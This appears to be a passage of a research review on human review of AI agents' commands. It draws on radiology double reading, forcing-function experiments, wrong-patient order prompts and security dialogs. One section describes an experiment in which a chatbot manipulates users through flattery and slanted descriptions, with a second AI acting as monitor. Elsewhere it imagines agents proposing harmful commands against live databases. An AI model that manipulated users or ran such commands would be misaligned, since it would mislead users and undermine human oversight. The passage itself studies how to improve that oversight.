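Sensitivity can't be compared between the countries because the researchers followed the women for different lengths of time. In the Netherlands, blinding raised sensitivity by almost 8 percentage points when every disagreement led to more tests, and by about 3 when a third reader could decide against them. In England, blinding made no difference to sensitivity but was associated with slightly fewer false alarms.

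The English figures are observational, and something other than blinding affected them. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), even though first readers had no earlier verdict to copy. Centers that used blinding may have had more experienced staff.

The Dutch result suggests that independent judgments help most when disagreement automatically leads to another test. In prediction before reveal, the same reviewer makes the independent judgment and decides what to do about a mismatch, so they can explain it away more easily than a third reader could.

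In the 99,013 blinded double readings in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers disagreed with the first by recalling another 612 women, of whom 82 (about 13%) had cancer. In the earlier example with invented figures for an agent's actions, only about 3% of mismatches involved a harmful action, even though harmful actions were somewhat more common than cancers are in screening.

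Second readers do better because they rarely object without cause. They recalled about 0.6% of the women whom the first reader had cleared, whereas the imagined reviewer's prediction differed from 20% of the good actions. Both readers answer the same narrow question and are trained to answer it in the same way. In England, each must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

### When the first reader is a machine

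Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied second readers who could see everything the first reader had marked, in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, the first reading came at random from the AI or one of five other radiologists. In only half the cases, the second reader was told whether the reading was the AI's or a radiologist's.

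The second readers helped, but they left many errors in place. With each breast counted separately, they found 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed and cleared 193 of 394 false alarms. They also raised 55 new false alarms and dismissed 13 cancers the first reader had marked correctly. Some of the 32 cancers they failed to find must have been very hard to see, so copying the first reader can't account for all of those misses.

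Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms. But when the first readings were equally wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. The second readers also corrected more errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading.

These radiologists seem much more skeptical than the ones in Dratsch's experiment. One possible reason is what they had learned about the AI beforehand. Dratsch's readers saw ten correct suggestions in a row, while Sossavi's got a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, and half of them had used it before. The tasks also differed, and most of the corrections were of false alarms, which readers in the eye-tracking study also handled well. The radiologists' skepticism also led to mistakes,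 as second readers wrongly dismissed 13 cancers, all of which the AI had marked.

RSNA, the society that publishes the journal *Radiology*, reports that Dratsch recommends teaching users how a system reasons, showing how probable each output is and making users feel accountable for their decisions. For agents, teaching users how the system reasons would mean giving reviewers a short list of the mistakes the agent tends to make, such as confusing the live database with the test one. Reading the list would take less effort than writing a prediction, and an experiment could compare the two.

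### A second look with too many false alarms

Judging first has been tried most widely in routine mammography. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 and required radiologists to interpret the images before seeing its marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that CAD use with digital screening mammograms in the United States grew from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

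Computer-aided detection (CAD) looked promising in early tests. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that were found between screening rounds. They recalled 42% of the cancers with CAD and 32% without it, but they also recalled more of the other cases, 24% compared with 17%.

In practice the benefit largely disappeared. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared mammograms read with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). The study covered more than 625,000 mammograms and 271 radiologists, and CAD improved no measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Earlier work by Fenton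 and colleagues, summarized in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, found more recalls with CAD but no more cancers detected.

The CAD marks were probably too unreliable to be worth the radiologists' attention. In the early test, CAD placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case and put at least one mark on 82% of the cases without cancer. In another study, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. Radiologists who dismiss that many marks have good reason to ignore the next one, and a reviewer who sees many harmless mismatches has the same reason to ignore the next mismatch.

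Lehman compared reading with CAD to reading without it, not two orders of reading, so this record doesn't show that reading first is a bad idea. It does show that a good reading order can't make up for a poor signal. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) points out that when radiologists get the AI's help at a second review of the same cases, any improvement may come from the AI or from looking again. A fair test of prediction before reveal would therefore need a comparison group that reviews each action twice without making a prediction.

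### Checklists and the gorilla

Radiology also has a counterpart to risk naming. Some departments use checklists or structured reports, in which the radiologist has to comment on each part of the image instead of writing freely. Both are meant to prevent "satisfaction of search", in which a radiologist finds one abnormality and then misses another.

Berbaum and colleagues studied this error by showing radiologists the same chest X-rays with and without an artificial nodule, a small round spot that might be cancer. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (2006), they tested whether a checklist would keep radiologists searching after they had found the nodule. The checklist did not solve the problem, because it makes people consider each item but can't make them search each area as carefully as they would if they expected to find something there.

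The form that Fogliato and colleagues used was in effect a structured report, but radiologists could complete it without answering every question because all 33 findings were preset to "no" and 0%. About three quarters of the probability estimates were still at 0% when the radiologists finished. The researchers couldn't tell whether the radiologists had ruled those findings out or left the default unchanged. An approval form with "no risk" already selected would have the same flaw. Blank fields would force an answer, but each radiologist would then have had to give 1,320 answers just on whether findings were present.

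A narrow question can also make people miss what it leaves out. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. In Haga's experiment with the defective triangle, students who pointed at every shape made much the same mistake.

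A radiologist who overlooks a gorilla in a lung scan has not failed a patient, because the gorilla is not a medical finding. But a reviewer could similarly check that a command will delete 40 accounts and not notice that it also switches off the backups. An open question on the form might help reviewers notice unexpected effects like this, but it can't guarantee that they will.

### What a reviewer has instead of an image

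A radiologist who reads first has the whole image that the AI analyzed, whereas a reviewer who predicts first has the programmer's request and a description of the system. If that description comes from the agent, the reviewer can adopt the agent's mistake about which database is live. To make the judgment independent, the software has to collect the facts itself, for instance by querying the database for its name.

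Reviewing an agent's action can require gathering facts, which takes time that radiologists don't need to spend. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, two radiologists together took an average of 21 seconds to decide whether to flag a mammogram. A programmer who has to work out how an unfamiliar database is organized could need many minutes to make a useful prediction. If an agent proposes hundreds of commands in a session, the programmer could do this for only a few of them.

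Radiologists' judgments can also usually be checked, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up will show whether a woman has cancer. Researchers can therefore count errors, and radiologists can learn from theirs. An agent's task often has several good answers, so predicting the database and the number of accounts is the reviewer's closest equivalent to a second reader's work. The radiology results provide little evidence about how well people would predict a whole plan.

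Screening does offer reviewers something they could copy almost directly, which is the recall. A recall is only a decision to look more closely, so a program can reasonably recall several healthy women for each one with cancer. A reviewer with a vague doubt about an agent's command has to either block it or let it through. A third option could be to run the command on a copy of the database, or count the accounts it would delete. The software could do this automatically whenever the reviewer's prediction differed from the agent's proposal, just as the Dutch program recalled every woman whose readers disagreed. The reviewer would then not have to decide which mismatches to test.

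## Do people catch more AI mistakes when they must answer first?

The idea of interrupting a person's first impression comes from medicine, where hospitals have used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" with doctors. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Much of the research on making people think before they accept AI advice relies on people paid to do small tasks online, because doctors are expensive and hard to recruit.

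Explanations from the AI often failed to help people catch more mistakes, though researchers had hoped they would. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2021 study in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. Studies of this kind usually measure overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accept.

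### Swapping one ingredient in a meal

Participants in the 2021 experiment saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor. A quarter of its suggestions were wrong because it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and proposed replacing an ingredient that contained little.

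Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and others worked without AI. The rest used one of three forcing functions:

- The suggestion stayed hidden until the person clicked a button to see it.
- The person chose a swap alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- The screen showed a message about processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

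The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people rejected its choice 36% of the time if they saw it immediately and 52% of the time with a forcing function. Half of those who rejected it then picked another wrong ingredient, but this matters less when reviewing agents, because a reviewer can stop a bad command without knowing the right one.

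People with no AI still did much better on the same questions. The forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Choosing the whole swap correctly was harder. On questions where the AI was wrong, people got it right 18% of the time without AI help, 3% with an immediate suggestion and 9% with a forcing function. They accepted the AI's complete swap 30% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 26% with a forcing function, a difference that could be due to chance.

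The paper doesn't report separate results for questions the AI got right. The last row of the table is therefore an estimate, based on the other two rows and the fact that a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. It suggests that forcing functions also made people reject some good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment in the same way. Overall, the gains and losses nearly canceled out.

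Participants rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. People who did best when the suggestions were wrong tended to trust and like the system least. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that people typically abandon everyday systems that demand mental effort, no matter how much the effort improves their decisions. He thinks professionals in high-stakes work may be more willing to accept that effort.

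Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed it more. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups got much better at finding the ingredient to remove, rising from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The common summary that forcing functions mainly help people who like to think therefore holds only for the harder part of the task.

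### Seeing the problem before the suggestion

Only the second of these forcing functions made people answer before they saw the AI's answer, and the researchers found no significant differences between the three. People who only waited did about as well, so we can't say that committing to an answer caused the improvement.

All three designs let people look at the meal before they saw the AI's suggestion. The researchers expected people to form their own answer during the 30-second wait and then compare it with the suggestion. A reviewer waiting on a greyed-out "approve" button has already seen the agent's command, so the experiment supports delaying the proposal more than it supports delaying approval.

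In the version with a button, people who never click it don't see the AI's suggestion, so it can neither mislead nor help them. People who review agents don't have this option, because they must see a command before approving it.

Other evidence for answering first is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they decided alone before seeing the AI's recommendation. The veterinary radiologists who answered first followed the AI slightly less, whether it was right or wrong. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested a method called "Lead and Reveal", in which people learning to program worked through the logic step by step before they saw the AI's code. It kept learners engaged better than the other methods they compared. Working through the logic first is similar to predicting an agent's command, but a method that keeps people engaged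 may not help them catch a bad command.

Forcing functions have also failed. In a 2026 experiment by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with advice from a biased AI. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the effect of the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, according to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles that people give language models, cites work in which forcing functions may have worsened automation bias.

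One possible reason for the psychiatric result is that bias can be invisible in a single case. If an AI overestimates the danger from one group of patients, each estimate may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only across many patients. Thinking harder about one patient would then not reveal the bias, whereas people in the meal experiment could see the overlooked ingredient on the plate.

### Naming an assumption or imagining a failure

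Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of risk naming. They had 214 people review AI-written plans for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a city council meeting. Each plan came with a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted mistake: one had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant steps.

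Participants first read the plan and draft and rated how ready they were to use. What happened next depended on their group:

| Group | What the person had to do |
|---|---|
| Control | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | Select a step and say what the AI might have assumed about the project that led to it |
| What if | Choose the most critical step, then say what would happen if it failed or changed |
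| Both | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if questions |

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted mistake.

People who answered the assumptions question missed the fewest mistakes and those who answered the what-if questions missed the most, a statistically significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed", so the study doesn't show that either kind of question is better than a click. Answering both kinds of question didn't reliably help, although people rated the combination as the most helpful.

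Even the advantage of the assumptions question is uncertain. The paper's appendix includes a statistical model that adjusts for the task and for differences between people. In that model, the assumptions group came last, with 33% accuracy compared with 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. Accuracy was also higher on plans with mistakes in the model, but lower on them in the raw results. This suggests that the researchers may have accidentally reversed the coding of right and wrong answers in the model. Until someone settles this, the study is weak support for any of the questions.

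The what-if questions resemble risk naming, but they ask about the failure of a step already in the plan. People can't choose a missing step as the most critical one, and few would choose an irrelevant one, so the question may have directed attention away from the mistake in two of the three faulty plans. Asking "What could go wrong with this plan?" would at least have let people answer that a step was missing.

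For each step, the assumptions question also included suggested answers written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. People could choose from these or write their own. Choosing from a list is closer to using a checklist than to thinking of a risk unaided.

Interviews with 12 other people show how the assumptions question can help. One participant had skimmed a draft and felt unsure how to begin checking it. The question led them to return to a step in the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the source material. Another participant found that the what-if questions interrupted their thinking. Six of the 12 preferred the assumptions question overall, and four preferred the what-if questions.

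None of the three forcing functions in the 2021 meal experiment required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues say the experiment did. Its results are therefore not evidence for risk naming.

### A reply to every warning

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a compulsory written answer in a longer exchange. They had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a work presentation on social media. At ten points in the two conversations, the chatbot's replies were meant to steer the user, for instance by flattering them or by describing one hotel warmly and a cheaper, better-rated one in a single plain sentence.

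For some participants, a separate AI monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, an animated dog barked and the screen showed the suspected type of manipulation and a question to think about. One group could dismiss the warning, and another had to write a reply before continuing.

| Group | How often people followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% |
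| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

The dismissable warning produced a significant improvement over no warning. The warning that required a written reply did not, although the researchers had predicted it would work best. The difference between the two warnings could be due to chance, so this isn't evidence that writing a reply did harm.

Two other groups learned about the types of manipulation before the conversations, and one of them also had to write an example. Neither group followed the chatbot's steering significantly less than people with no preparation.

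The dismissable warning worked even though people rarely recognized manipulation on their own. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Similarly, a reviewer who can't say what is wrong with a command might still hesitate when a monitor flags it. If so, most of the benefit comes from the warning, and adding an answer box would help little.

### When checking is worth the effort

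Vasconcelos and colleagues explain overreliance differently. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right, often without realizing it, so laziness or bias alone doesn't explain why they accept wrong suggestions. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip the check. Their example is the 2021 food task, where judging the AI's estimates for each ingredient takes about as much effort as judging the meal.

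Five studies with 731 people tested this idea. Most participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually getting one maze in five wrong. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the path.

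On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path didn't reliably reduce overreliance, but it did on large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where solving the maze unaided took far more work than following a line. An explanation that listed the same path in words ("left, up, right") left people to trace it themselves, and was no better than a suggestion with no explanation.

In the most extreme version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The group is small, but the result suggests that people will reject a wrong suggestion without any forcing when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

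People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they were paid more for correct answers. In the fourth study, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly.

Agents are a difficult case because their harmful actions can be too rare to justify a slow check. On average, a perfect check is worth the chance that the suggestion is wrong multiplied by the amount saved by catching the mistake. When one suggestion in five is wrong, that is 10 cents at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower one. If one in 1,000 of an agent's commands is harmful and each harmful command does $500 of damage, a perfect check is worth 50 cents per command, or 30 seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. A two-minute check would use $2 of that time, so a programmer could rationally skip it.

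A forced response slows down approval without thought, but it doesn't make the check easier or the mistake more likely. This suggests that a reviewer will still skip the check if an empty answer takes less effort. Software that counts the accounts a command will delete and shows "312, expected 40" in red makes the check easier.

This approach will often be harder than it was in the mazes, where the highlighted path always revealed the AI's error. An agent's explanation can be plausible but wrong, and many actions can't be independently checked by something as simple as counting accounts.

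*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) compared a forcing function directly with a complete explanation. People received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full one, or a partial one meant to make them work out the rest. In the first study, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and in the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. This fits the effort-and-benefit account, since people can check a complete solution without first reconstructing it.

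Risk naming asks reviewers to think of an objection, but an interface can also supply one. In *Dissenting Explanations*, people tried to identify deceptive reviews with AI help. Showing them an explanation for the answer opposite to the AI's reduced overreliance on the AI without lowering their overall accuracy. When people review an agent's commands, a second AI model could write the strongest case against each command, but it would have to do this for every harmless command too.

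Changing how the AI words its advice may also help. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. When a biased AI gave them recommendations, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it gave descriptive flags instead, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without AI. A permission prompt has to propose an action, but it could describe what the command would do and leave out the agent's reasons for running it.

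Better incentives reduce overreliance on AI but don't eliminate it. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes research by Steven Shaw of the Wharton School and colleagues on how people reason when AI is always available. According to a summary by Shimabukuro (2026), financial incentives raised the share of faulty AI answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. Even with both payment and feedback, people were 44 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

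### What an interruption can't fix

In a blog post, Jessica Hullman (2022), a computer scientist who studies how people use data, doubts that forcing functions are a general remedy. She argues that if a brief interruption is enough to improve people's decisions, they probably weren't deliberating before it, so the improvement is better evidence of their inattention than of how to help them reason. She is also wary of claims that a small nudge has a big effect, because people can be thoughtless for different reasons and react differently to the same interruption.

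She expects the harder problems when people do think but rely on mistaken beliefs or intuitions. An interruption gives these people more time but no new information. For example, a reviewer who believes that only fake accounts have "test" in their addresses may honestly answer that nothing could go wrong.

Hullman accepts that asking people to stop and think may have a large effect compared with the alternatives, but she would rather researchers say so openly than credit a more elaborate design. A commenter on her post suggests using a simple interruption as the baseline for testing more specific ways of guiding attention. For agent review, this would mean comparing reviewers who must name a risk with reviewers who see the same screen for the same length of time but don't have to answer.

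The experiments rarely separate the effect of answering a question from the effect of extra time. The meal experiment included a wait, but it came before the suggestion. Ghosh's control group clicked "Proceed" without an enforced pause. The chatbot study's comparison of the two warnings comes closest to isolating the effect of answering, and answering made no detectable difference.

### Frequent mistakes and short sessions

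These experiments also differ from the review of an agent's actions in that mistakes were common and each participant had few items to review.

| Experiment | What people judged | Items per person | Share wrong or manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Ingredient swaps | 24 | 25% |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Maze exits | usually 15 or 30 | about 20% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Plans and drafts | 5 | 60% |
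| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Chatbot messages | 28 | 36% |

None of these tasks involved commands that could damage a real system. The approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues did involve an agent's actions, but no forced response.

Whether a forcing function is worthwhile depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. In the meal experiment, the forcing function raised people's accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by roughly 5 when the AI was right. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so these effects almost balanced. If the same effects held for 1,000 suggestions of which only 10 were wrong, people would give about 2 more right answers on the wrong suggestions and about 50 fewer on the rest.

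The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be chance, so there could be far fewer than 50 needless rejections. Preventing two disasters might also be worth 50 needless rejections. But an experiment in which a quarter of the suggestions are wrong can make a forcing function look nearly harmless when it would lead people to reject many correct suggestions in ordinary use.

Frequent mistakes also give people a reason to keep looking. In the maze tasks, participants practiced with the AI first and learned immediately whether each answer was right, so they knew the AI made mistakes. A programmer whose agent has proposed hundreds of good commands has learned to expect the next one to be good too.

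The sessions were too short to test habituation well. Participants in the meal experiment finished in about 15 minutes on average and used each design for only 13 questions, including one for practice. Anthropic's testers caught the fewest dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, and nobody in these four experiments saw that many.

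## Is a typed answer better than a click, and what does it cost?

Hospital doctors answer far more prompts than the people in these experiments did, and hospitals have tested whether a typed answer prevents more errors than a click. Many doctors order drugs and tests on a computer, and sometimes they open the wrong patient's record, so a sensible order goes to someone who doesn't need it. An agent that runs a correct command on the wrong database makes much the same mistake.

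### Retyping a patient's details

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, randomly assigned 4,028 doctors and other staff to three groups and followed 901,776 ordering sessions. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes what each group had to do:

- One group ordered as usual.
- One group saw the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click once to confirm them.
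- One group could not open the order screen until they had typed the patient's initials, gender and age.

Compared with ordering as usual, the click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and retyping reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The two ranges don't overlap, so retyping very probably worked better than clicking. Retyping added 6.6 seconds per session.

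Neither measure came close to eliminating the errors. The researchers had earlier estimated that 58 of every 100,000 orders were for the wrong patient. At that rate, about 49 would remain with the click and about 35 with retyping.

The researchers counted errors by searching the records for orders that a doctor placed, withdrew within 10 minutes, and placed again for a different patient within the next 10. They telephoned doctors about 223 such events, and 170 were orders for the wrong patient. This method misses errors that the doctor never noticed, which are the most likely to reach a patient, so the trial can't show whether retyping reduced those too.

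Retyping, unlike a click, gives the software an answer to check. A doctor who means to treat one patient but has another's record open may type the intended patient's initials, in effect predicting which record is open, and the software will then reject the initials.

This works only if the doctor answers from memory. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a similar system at St. Barnabas Hospital in the Bronx, where doctors had to type the patient's initials and year of birth. The prompt left about a quarter of the screen visible, so doctors could copy both from the top of the open record. A copied answer always matches that record, even when it belongs to the wrong patient.

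Wrong-patient orders in that emergency department still fell from about six a week to four during the eight-week trial. The department's share of all such errors in the health system fell from 37% to 19%, so the improvement wasn't part of a general decline. Some doctors said the prompt made them notice they had the wrong patient before they typed anything, so the interruption alone seems to have been enough for them.

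### A pause of two and a half seconds

In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested a forced pause in five emergency departments. A dialog at the start of each ordering session asked the doctor to confirm the patient's identity, but the doctor could not click to confirm until 2.5 seconds had passed. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later, the rate was still 24.8% lower than before the dialog.

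This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed, especially over two years. The initial reduction held up when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a comparison group. That reduction falls between the 16% for Adelman's click and the 40% for retyping, but the studies were done in different hospitals, so the difference between a pause and a typed answer remains uncertain.

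How long the effect lasted matters more for reviewing agents' actions. Doctors looked at the dialog for an average of 4.2 seconds, and it added 2.1 minutes to a shift, so they must have seen it about 30 times per shift. Anyone who worked there for the full two years probably saw it thousands of times. Most of the effect remained, though habituation may have weakened it.

But Green and colleagues calculated that preventing one error took about 1,300 dialogs, which added up to 1.5 hours of doctors' time. According to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, doctors backed out of about 1 in 200 sessions because they had the wrong patient. That is much more often than once in 1,300, so they would probably have noticed most of these mistakes on their own before placing an order.

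Some hospitals have reduced wrong-patient orders without giving doctors an extra step or taking more of their time. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients, and these errors were less common when the record showed the patient's photograph. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found 40% lower odds of such an error with a photograph in a children's hospital system (*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*). Both studies are observational, and patients with photographs may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

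Adelman's group also changed how a newborn intensive care unit named its patients. Babies who would all have been called "Babygirl" became "Wendysgirl" or "Brendasgirl", after their mothers, and the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. A company could give its live database a name that nobody would confuse with the test database's name. It makes sense to do this before asking reviewers to type anything.

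### Security warnings after many repetitions

In the hospital trials, the question stayed the same each time. Computer-security researchers have tested whether people notice when the text of a familiar prompt changes.

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) reports three online experiments with fake dialogs. In the first, 2,277 people who thought they were evaluating online games saw a request to install software published by either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". In the second, 573 people saw a game's request either to store a cookie (a small file that websites routinely save) or to access every file on the computer.

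Some people had to retype the publisher's name or the requested permission before they could agree, and they couldn't paste it. For others, a yellow highlight spread to the important text, and they had to wait five seconds before they could agree. The table shows how many people went ahead.

| | Suspicious request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Installing software, ordinary dialog | 61% | 63% |
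| Installing software, highlight and delay | 31% | 60% |
| Installing software, retyping | 32% | 60% |
| Granting permission, ordinary dialog | 51% | 57% |
| Granting permission, highlight and delay | 27% | 36% |
| Granting permission, retyping | 7% | 23% |

In the first experiment, retyping halved the number of risky installations and hardly affected the harmless ones. The highlight and delay did just as well. In the second, retyping nearly eliminated risky approvals, but it also cut harmless approvals by more than half. Only 58 people in that experiment had to retype, so these figures are rough. People may have given up because typing was tedious and they had little to lose by skipping a game. A programmer who needs a command to run would be more likely to type the answer.

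People who see the important words as they retype them can still make the wrong choice. Of the 31 people who retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and still installed the software, 23 could pick out the fake name from a list afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had recognized the errors in the name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. A reviewer could likewise type the name of the live database correctly and still approve the command because they expect to restore any lost data from backups.

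The third experiment tested habituation. People had five minutes to dismiss as many identical dialogs as they could by clicking "yes". Each dialog contained a line of text that counted the dialogs dismissed so far. After 150 seconds, that line changed to an instruction to click "no" and finish early. The researchers recorded how many people did so the first time it appeared:

- 14% with an ordinary dialog
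- 15% with the text in high-contrast colors
- 58% when people had to drag the mouse across the text
- 59% with the highlight and delay
- 73% when people had to retype the text

The study could not measure how much attention people had lost, because everyone had seen many dialogs before the text changed. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) repeated the study and varied the number of repetitions. According to *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019), the change came after 1, 3 or 20 dialogs, or after 150 seconds of them. With the ordinary dialog, more repetition reduced the share of people who responded to the change to a third. Some of the other designs also lost part of their effect, but retyping and dragging did not.

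This is the strongest evidence that making people interact with the text helps beyond the delay it causes. People can learn to look away from the important words during a delay, but they have to read the words every time to retype them. However, retyping stayed slow with practice, while people got faster at dragging the mouse. In the 2013 study, the median time for dragging fell from 37 seconds at the first attempt to under five. The researchers therefore preferred dragging as a compromise.

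Busse and colleagues thought the earlier experiments were too artificial because participants lost almost nothing by ignoring a dialog. They ran a version with 1,236 people in which each correct click earned a small bonus and a wrong one erased everything earned so far. People made fewer wrong choices when money was at stake, and fewer still when the bonus per click was larger. Losing the bonus for the first time also made people more careful, at least briefly. By analogy, a reviewer may pay more attention for a while after approving a command that causes damage, but a company can't rely on accidents to keep its reviewers alert.

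All of these dialogs were easier to judge than most of an agent's commands, because anyone who read the new text knew exactly what to do. Like pointing and calling, retyping should help most when the danger is visible in the words themselves, as when a command names the wrong database.

### When a stop holds up the right action

A prompt that is hard to get past can delay something urgent. In 2010, Strom and colleagues reported a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals that tested a way to stop clinicians from ordering a dangerous drug combination. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can make its effect too strong. When a clinician in one group tried to order both, the system blocked the order, and the clinician usually had to call the pharmacy to override the block. The other group worked under the hospitals' standard practice.

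The stop worked very well by the trial's main measure. Penn Medicine reports that clinicians did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the other group. But after six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that some of the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four patients was harmed.

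The stop produced 194 alerts, so it led to about 85 more abandoned orders than standard practice would have. Comparing that number with the four patients whose treatment it delayed may make the stop look better than it was, because the trial counted every abandoned order as a success, including any for a patient who needed the drug. A company would make the same mistake if it judged a forced-response protocol only by how many commands reviewers rejected, because that number includes false rejections.

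Prompts can also create delays by accident. While testing the system at St. Barnabas, the team found that a doctor who misidentified a patient could be locked out of ordering anything for that patient for the rest of the visit. They fixed this before the system went into full use. An agent's approval system likewise needs a way to proceed when the reviewer can't answer the question. If an agent proposes an urgent security fix at night and the reviewer on duty can't answer a question about the database, the company must be able to reach someone who can.

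A milder requirement avoids some of this risk but may achieve nothing. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), a companion trial, tested an alert that clinicians had to respond to against an ordinary passive one. Both alerts warned against combining warfarin with a common group of painkillers. The required response did not make clinicians more likely to drop the order. A doctor who has a reason for prescribing both drugs can respond and continue, much like a reviewer who has read a command and trusts it.

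### Talking, tiredness and hurry

Giving an answer also takes attention away from the thing the answer is about. Advanced drivers sometimes describe aloud what they see and think as they drive, as British train drivers do in risk-triggered commentary. In two experiments reported in *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses*, Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014) had average drivers respond to hazards while either giving a commentary or staying silent.

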